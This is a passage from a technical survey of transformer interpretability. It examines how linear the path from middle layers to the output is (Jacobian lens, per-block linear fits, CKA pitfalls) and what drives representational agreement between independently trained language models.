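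All these methods use the residual stream at a single position, so part of a linear map's error comes from information that later attention blocks bring in from other positions, rather than from a nonlinear function of x_ℓ. The error e(x) in the identifiability argument includes both kinds of error.

### Replacing the later layers with an average slope

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which replaces all the later layers with a single matrix. This matrix is an average of Jacobians and is not fitted to predictions. Each Jacobian is a matrix of slopes that gives the change in each entry of the final stream vector for a small change in each entry of x_ℓ. The method averages over 1,000 prompts, over positions, and over the effects on the current and all later positions. In roughly the first third of the model,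 the resulting predictions are noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

A function's average slope can differ from the slope of its best linear approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two are equal if the inputs follow a normal distribution. For the function h³, both slopes are 3 if h is standard normal, but the best line explains only 60% of the variance. If h is uniform between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1, the best slope is 0.6, and the best line explains 84%. The Jacobian lens can therefore go wrong either because the path is curved or because its average slope differs from the best one.

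Only the error from curvature matters for the argument about earlier layers, because no choice of M removes it. Yan and colleagues found that both kinds of error decrease toward the last layer in Qwen3-8B. Their target was the average of the final stream vectors at the current and later positions, not x_L at one position. They also found, though, that a change to the stream in later layers has much of its effect at the same or nearby positions, so the difference should matter less there.

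### How much similarity the skip path produces

The map from one layer to the next looks almost perfectly linear when the layers' vectors are compared directly. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) computed the share of variation in one layer's vectors explained by the best linear map from the previous layer. The share was about 0.99 in models such as GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM.

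The skip connection can produce this number almost by itself. Suppose the variation in a layer's contribution is a tenth the size of the variation in the stream, and no linear map can predict any of it. The previous layer still explains

1/(1 + 0.1²) = 0.99

of the next one. After 40 such layers, it explains only 1/1.01⁴⁰, or 67%. Razzhigaev and colleagues noted that contributions were small compared with the stream, and that linearity dropped substantially when they left out the skip connection and predicted only the contribution.

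They also found that average linearity, measured with the skip connection, decreased during pretraining. In another experiment, they added a training penalty that pushed the vectors of neighboring layers to point in the same direction. The penalty made the layers less linear and raised a 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language tasks from 43.3 to 46.1. The vectors of neighboring layers can therefore become more similar while the map between those layers becomes less linear.

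Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured the similarity between layers across the whole network using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Their effective depth is 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer with itself. It equals 1 if all layers are identical up to rotation and scaling, and the number of layers if they are completely dissimilar.

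For comparison, they considered a stream in which all contributions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The CKA between layers ℓ and m, with ℓ < m, is then ℓ/m, and the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which is less than 2 for any number of layers. The ratio ℓ/m is also the share of variance in layer m that layer ℓ explains linearly. The layer halfway through therefore explains half of the variance in the final stream, so the bound 2R² − 1 is zero there.

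Of 16 models, 15 had an effective depth below this reference value, most of them by 20% to 44%, so their layers were more similar than uncorrelated contributions would make them. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to correlations between contributions. But networks with random weights had similar effective depths. The table shows the results converted to average CKA.

| Model | Trained | Random weights | Uncorrelated contributions |
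|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

Training made Llama's layers less similar to each other and Qwen's more similar, and it left OLMo's average similarity unchanged. High similarity between layers is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a simple path to its output. Gahtan and colleagues also averaged the vectors over all tokens in a passage, which can hide differences at individual tokens.

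### Individual blocks without the skip connection

Predicting only a block's contribution is a stricter test of linearity, because the skip connection cannot raise the score. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) calculated the best linear prediction of each MLP block's output from its input in three small models. The table gives R² on held-out text.

| MLP block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
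|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, but different blocks are nearly linear in each. Replacing the second MLP block with its best linear approximation raised perplexity by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. Architecture alone therefore does not determine how linear each part of the path is, so anyone whose argument relies on linearity has to check it in each trained model.

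Whipp also tested whether simple products of input features could explain the nonlinear part. Adding 16 product terms to the linear map increased R² by less than 0.01 for the typical block and by at most 0.13 for any block. Terms such as a² in the write-and-erase example therefore seem to account for little of what these blocks compute. The nonlinear part is still large enough for two models to differ, even if its form is more complicated than these products.

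How linear the path appears also depends on how the linear map is fitted. For the second block of GPT-2, a linear map that Whipp trained by gradient descent reached an R² of about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution reached 0.95. Lenses and readouts trained by gradient descent could similarly make the path look less linear than it is.

Salfati measured how linear whole blocks of Mistral 7B are, including attention but again without the skip connection. R² was 0.17 in the first block, 0.45 in block 5, 0.58 in block 15, 0.64 in block 25 and 0.93 in the last. These figures are rougher than Whipp's because Salfati used only 8,192 tokens for the fit, twice the number of entries in the stream. R² also gives large entries more weight, so a last block that mostly removed massive activations could have a high R² regardless of what else it did.

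Blocks that are each nearly linear need not form a nearly linear path. Replacing Mistral's last block with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, but when Salfati replaced five blocks one after another, perplexity rose by 151 and the R² of the approximations fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Each replacement passes on its own error and changes the inputs to the next approximation. The experiment does not measure e(x), because a map fitted directly from layer ℓ to the end avoids this accumulation.

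Late layers may be easier to approximate because they depend less on each other. Csordás and colleagues used causal interventions and found that layers in the second half of the network do not build further on the intermediate results of earlier layers. This limits how far an error in one late layer can spread, but it does not make each layer's contribution linear.

### Straight paths through the network

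Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied 38 language models. For each block, they computed the Jacobian without the skip connection and identified the directions in which small changes to the input have the largest effect. These directions and the corresponding output directions largely agreed across blocks in trained models, but not in models with random weights.

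Aubry and colleagues also measured how straight a token's path through the layers is. They rescaled every step to length 1 and divided the number of steps by the distance from start to end. A straight path scores 1, and a path of L perpendicular steps scores √L, or 5.7 for 32 layers. Trained models averaged 4.25 and models with random weights averaged 6.54, so training made the paths straighter, but they were still far from straight.

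A straight path does not imply a linear map. If every layer adds the same vector v(x), the path for each text is straight, but v(x) can depend on the text in any nonlinear way. Conversely, a network that gradually rotates all its vectors has curved paths but a linear map.

The agreement between Jacobians is more relevant to the argument, because it concerns how the blocks respond to changes in their input. But each Jacobian describes only small changes around one text. If the Jacobians differ between texts, no single matrix M works for every text, even if the Jacobians of different blocks agree on each one.

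### What a good linear prediction can leave out

A linear map from a middle layer could have a high R², reproducing almost all the variance of the final stream, and still miss much of the information that determines the prediction. In GPT-2, Salfati found that 2 of the 768 directions in the stream contained 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the 8 directions with the most variance in blocks 3 to 8 preserved about 95% of it, but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. With 256 directions and about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145.

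A linear map M that perfectly predicts the output from a middle layer determines that layer only if M is invertible. Suppose the middle layer is x_ℓ = (a, b, h) and a later block subtracts h, so the output is x_L = (a, b, 0). A linear map then predicts x_L exactly, but h can be any function of the text. If the later blocks instead multiply h by 0.01, M is invertible, but M⁻¹ multiplies any error in that entry by 100.

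Measuring how much of the middle layer's information survives in x_L would require fitting a map from x_L back to x_ℓ. Yom Din and colleagues fitted maps only from earlier to later layers, and a lens likewise measures how well a middle layer predicts the output.

Evidence suggests that middle layers contain information that the last layers discard or make harder to use. In an example from the Jacobian lens paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to count to five and introspect deeply. The readout from the middle layers includes "halfway" and "done", words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the predicted next token dominates the readout, though the final embedding may still contain traces of the earlier concepts.

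*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used the vectors from every layer of several models as features for 32 text tasks. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialized for predicting tokens.

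Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results favors the intermediate layers somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain differences as large as 16%. Clustering and reranking depend on distances between vectors, which a linear map can change, so a worse result at the last layer is compatible with a perfectly linear path. Classification is better evidence about the path, because an invertible linear map preserves what a linear classifier can detect.

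## Agreement between independently trained networks, layer by layer

If separately trained networks agreed only because of their outputs, their agreement should be highest at the last layer and fall steadily toward the first. Shared inputs would produce the reverse pattern, because the networks start from the same tokens and each layer then applies different learned weights. If both outputs and inputs contribute, agreement should be lowest somewhere in the middle.

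A shared architecture or optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) could also cause agreement at any depth. The architecture could make networks similar before any training, and the optimizer could lead separate runs to the same solution when many are equally good. The evidence comes from networks with similar loss, and sometimes from networks that differ much more.

### Attention heads in 1,210 training runs

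Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style models. Of these, 24 had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 attention heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks and with or without weight decay. They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two were 12-layer versions of GPT-2 Small, each trained 5 times on 9 billion tokens. Runs of the same kind of model differed only in their seed.

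The heads of an attention block work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights that determine how much information it takes from that token and each earlier one. To compare two heads, Bali and colleagues turned each head's table of weights for a prompt into a vector, computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and averaged it over 100 prompts. For every head in a reference run, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other run. The head's stability is the average similarity of these best matches.

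In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLP blocks, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the last layers. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through. If agreement came only from the outputs, it would have been lowest in layer 1, so the outputs alone cannot explain this pattern.

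When Bali and colleagues allowed matches in any layer, most heads still matched a head at about the same depth, although matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out. Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer. This may account for part of the dip, because distinct heads each need a separate match and can't all be matched by one shared pattern, as similar heads can. The unstable heads were not simply unimportant, since removing them in later layers tended to raise perplexity more than removing stable heads did, though the correlations were small and noisy.

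Weight decay made heads more stable across runs in all models without MLP blocks and in the 8- and 12-layer models with them. It had little effect in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks. Perplexity hardly changed. Braun and colleagues showed that minimizing the squared weights fixes the hidden geometry of a linear network, which suggests why weight decay could make heads more stable.

Bali and colleagues also found that layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. But across the eight kinds of 8-layer model, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84, and each value is based on only eight layers.

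### Why the residual stream can be steadier than its parts

Bali and colleagues also used CKA to compare the residual stream after each attention block. The stream consistently scored higher than the heads, and weight decay made no major difference to its scores.

The summed output of several blocks can agree across runs better than the output of each block does. Suppose two blocks together have to add a number s to the stream. In each run, one block adds s/2 + e and the other adds s/2 − e, where e has the same variance as s but is unrelated across runs. The correlation between two runs is then 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2 for each block, but the sums are identical.

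A sum can also agree better between runs than its individual terms do, without any cancellation. If each of eight heads writes the same signal plus independent noise with four times the signal's variance, a single head's correlation between runs is again 0.2. Summing the heads multiplies the signal's variance by 64 but the noise's by only 8, so the correlation rises to 64/(64 + 32), or 0.67.

However, the higher score of the stream does not prove that it agrees better, because the two scores are on different scales. The head score compares where heads attend, not what they write into the stream. It also stays well above zero for very different heads. If one head always attends to the current token and another spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, their cosine similarity on a prompt of n tokens is

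√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n)

This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but the score itself could cause some of that fall.

Comparisons between different parts of a network are safer when they use the same score. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) does this for two- and four-layer transformers trained from 30 seeds on artificial languages. Over 435 pairs of runs, the average CKA was about 0.25 for attention layers. For MLP layers, it was 0.54 in the two-layer models and 0.47 in the four-layer models. Attention layers therefore agreed less than MLP layers, but these averages combine all depths and do not include the residual stream.

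### What CKA misses

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA as a way to compare neural networks in 2019. To compute its linear version, we subtract the average vector from each network's vectors and write them as the rows of two matrices, X and X′, with one row per input. Then

CKA = |XᵀX′|² / (|XᵀX| |X′ᵀX′|)

where |·|² is the sum of squared entries. The directions in which the vectors vary most dominate this score.

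Let a, b and c be independent quantities with variance 1. If one network computes (10a, b) and another computes (a, 10b), an invertible linear map relates them exactly, but their CKA is only 200/10,001, or about 0.02. If the other network computes (10a, c) instead, the CKA is 0.9999, although the second entries are unrelated. A few large coordinates can therefore hide either agreement or disagreement in all the others. This is a practical concern because trained networks can have such coordinates, known as massive activations.

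*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses the language model BERT to demonstrate the problem. Its test removes the directions with the least variance from a layer's vectors and compares the remaining vectors with the originals. Until almost all directions were gone, CKA was higher for this comparison than for the same layer in two models trained from different seeds. Still, CKA was higher between layer 7 of one BERT model and layer 7 of the other than between layer 7 and layers 4 and 10 of the same model. A distance based on the best rotation was less sensitive to depth, separating layers only when they were four or five apart.

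Linear CKA also depends on the number of inputs. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors, each with d independent entries of equal variance, it is about d/(d + n). With 100 vectors of 512 entries each, unrelated networks would score 0.84.

Bali and colleagues used 100 prompts and a distance-based version of CKA. This version has a similar problem, because random vectors in many dimensions are all about equally far apart. If each prompt supplied only one vector, this bias could partly explain their high scores for the stream. The bias is weaker in trained networks, whose vectors vary mostly in a small number of directions.

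### Alignment of retrained networks

Fitting an explicit map between two networks avoids some of these problems. Many such comparisons use Pythia, a family of open models. *PolyPythias* (2025) released 45 more training runs, so ten seeds are available at each of five model sizes.

Nelson and colleagues compared two runs of Pythia-160M, two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18 and two pairs of masked autoencoders. For each pair, they fitted several kinds of map from one network's vectors to the other's. The table gives the average error left after fitting, divided by the largest distance between any two vectors.

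| Pair | Reordering and sign flips | Rigid map with rescaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |

For Pythia and ResNet-18, Nelson and colleagues compared the penultimate layer, whose vectors the output layer turns directly into logits. Their comparison therefore tests the linear identifiability theorem for final embeddings and gives no information about middle layers. For Pythia, allowing any linear map instead of a rigid one reduced the error only from 0.150 to 0.131. This fits the earlier result that final normalization restricts the map to a rotation or reflection, apart from the gains.

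The masked autoencoders had much smaller linear errors than Pythia, although the linear identifiability theorem covers Pythia's final embeddings but not the autoencoders' middle layer. One possible reason is that Nelson and colleagues averaged each autoencoder's vectors over all patches of an image, which can smooth out differences.

The size of the errors is hard to interpret. A single outlying vector can increase the largest distance and make every error look small. We also cannot convert 0.131 into a share of variance without knowing the error from predicting the average vector. Nelson and colleagues fitted and tested the maps on the same data, which favors the linear map because it has the most free parameters.

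McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, examined earlier layers in nine runs of Pythia-70m using sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a stream vector from a small number of directions. When McCann applied an autoencoder from one run to the stream of another, it rebuilt the vectors less accurately than predicting their average would. After McCann rotated the second stream to match the first, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance at the internal layers tested, within 2.5 percentage points of its performance on its own run.

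This is the best evidence here that the middle streams of retrained language models agree up to a rotation. But explained variance, like CKA, can be high even if the networks disagree in many directions. A few directions can contain most of the variance, as Salfati found in GPT-2, so a rotation that aligns those few can score well.

McCann also found that 98% of features had a close counterpart in the other run before any rotation. This is puzzling, because after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a typical feature's best match should have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, even among several thousand candidates. The autoencoders' training might explain the matches, for instance if both started from the same random directions and stayed close to them. The reconstruction test is therefore more convincing than the matching features.

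### Agreement from shared inputs

Networks can agree strongly at the bottom without having learned anything. Suppose two untrained networks each assign an independent random vector to every token in the vocabulary. Over many positions in a text, the linear CKA between their token embeddings is about

s / (s + 1/d)

where s is the probability that two randomly chosen positions contain the same token. If s = 0.01 and d = 512, the CKA is 0.84. The networks share only the text, but in both of them a repeated token gets the same vector every time. High agreement in the first layers therefore does not require any constraint from the outputs.

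*When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) reports the pattern we would expect from shared inputs. It compares 12-block models, trained on different collections of artificial tables, on the same real data. For three of the models, the average CKA between each pair was about 0.94 in the first six blocks and between 0.72 and 0.82 in the last six. A fourth model differed most from the others in the late blocks. There was no particular reason to expect equal outputs from models trained on different data, but the early blocks of the first three still agreed closely.

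Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found a larger drop in similarity across 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 reasoning questions and compared the stream at the last token of each prompt. They split each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models.

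The size of this drop is uncertain, because a separate comparison in the same paper gives 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep layers. That comparison also gives a CKA of zero for the token embeddings, which Usama and Chang attribute to the models' different vocabularies. A simpler possible explanation is that every prompt ended in the same token, which would make x_0 at that position identical for all 800 questions and leave no variation to compare.

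### Agreement from a shared architecture

Usama and Chang also compared the 14 models with untrained versions that had random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. The small sample could account for much of the untrained models' score, since with 800 questions even unrelated random vectors would score about 0.72 for d = 2,048 and 0.84 for d = 4,096.

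A second measure is less vulnerable to this bias. For each question, Usama and Chang found the five other questions with the most similar vectors in each model. Two untrained models shared 59% of these neighbors on average and two trained models shared 44%, while chance would give less than 1%. By this measure, training made the models less alike. Untrained transformers agree probably because random attention mixes the vectors of many tokens, which gives similar vectors to questions with many words in common.

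*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of Pythia, which is a transformer, with an RWKV model, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. Both models had 32 layers, vectors with 4,096 entries and the same tokenizer, and both were originally trained on the same collection of text.

The CKA between same-numbered layers of the two networks averaged 0.05, but linear maps fitted between those layers explained 87% of the variance on average. Fitting and testing on the same 22,400 vectors inflates this figure, though pure noise would give only about 18%. On new text, and after rescaling every entry to equal variance, linear maps at five layers explained an average of 49% of the variance in one direction and 54% in the other. The two networks therefore had substantial linear agreement that CKA barely detected.

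Linear maps from a layer of one network to a differently numbered layer of another explained 84% of the variance on average, almost as much as maps between layers with the same number. Layers of a single network can often predict each other well because of the skip connections, so a good linear map between two networks' middle layers does not show that the networks perform the same computation at each step.

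Another way to compare networks is stitching, which connects the first layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter. It tests whether the later layers can use the vectors the adapter produces. According to Kotama and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method for image networks.

Kotama and colleagues used an adapter to connect the first 5 layers of Pythia to the last 27 layers of RWKV. On science questions, the combined model was about as accurate as RWKV alone. However, the combined models predicted Wikipedia text much worse than the originals, so the adapter had translated only part of the information the later layers use. Even when two models can be connected successfully, their original vectors may not agree closely, since many of the differences may have little effect on the later layers.

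### Agreement from training

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found a small amount of agreement between the individual coordinate axes of different networks. They matched each entry of one model's vectors with the most correlated entry in another model, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's vectors. Equal outputs cannot explain the agreement, because a rotated copy of a model has the same outputs.

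In 12 comparisons with Pythia-160M, the average correlation was 0.27 using the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, with a small drop in every comparison. Two Pythia-160M runs that differed only in seed had a higher correlation using the original axes, 0.30, but a similar drop after rotation. de Varda and colleagues mention two possible causes: operations that act on each coordinate separately, and the Adam optimizer, which adjusts its step size separately for each weight. CKA cannot detect this kind of agreement because rotations do not change its value.

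What a model learns early in training can also affect its later agreement with other models. Schulz and colleagues trained some of their two-layer models on part of a grammar for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) before moving to the full grammar. The average CKA between attention layers of different seeds rose from 0.249 to 0.303, while the average for MLP layers fell slightly, from 0.535 to 0.511.

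Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, compared four 14-layer models trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. One started from random weights. The other three were first trained on logical derivations, simple algorithms or artificial bracket languages. All four began language training with new random token embeddings and unembeddings, so only the layers in between kept anything from the earlier training.

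The final perplexities ranged from 11.07 to 11.18, a difference in loss of only 0.01. But the model that had started with logic was less similar to the randomly started one than the other two were, particularly in layers 4 to 9. It also averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for the randomly started model. The two models therefore behaved differently despite their nearly equal loss, and the difference in their middle layers may have contributed to the difference in skills. This is stronger evidence about language models than the results from Nielsen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, which also had similar loss but whose embeddings had only two dimensions.

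### What the outputs might still explain

Usama and Chang found that models' middle layers were more similar on questions where two models gave different answers (average CKA 0.951) than on questions where they gave the same answer (0.906). If equal outputs made middle layers agree, we would expect the reverse. This is weak evidence against an effect of the outputs, because models can choose the same answer with very different probabilities. The two groups also contain different questions, and CKA was generally higher on questions that most models got wrong.

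The last layers provide better evidence that the outputs have an effect. In Bali and colleagues' retrained models, which shared their vocabulary and training data, heads became more stable again toward the last layers. Shared inputs alone would not produce this rise. In Usama and Chang's comparison, where vocabularies and training data differed, agreement was lowest in the later layers. We would expect this contrast if similar outputs make the last layers more alike, although the two studies used different measures.

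In the middle layers, it is much harder to separate the effect of the outputs from other causes of agreement. McCann's results suggest that the residual streams there can agree closely up to a rotation, but those Pythia runs also shared their inputs, architecture and optimizer. The models of Cheng and colleagues shared all of these and reached nearly the same loss, yet different starting weights were enough to cause a lasting difference in the middle layers.
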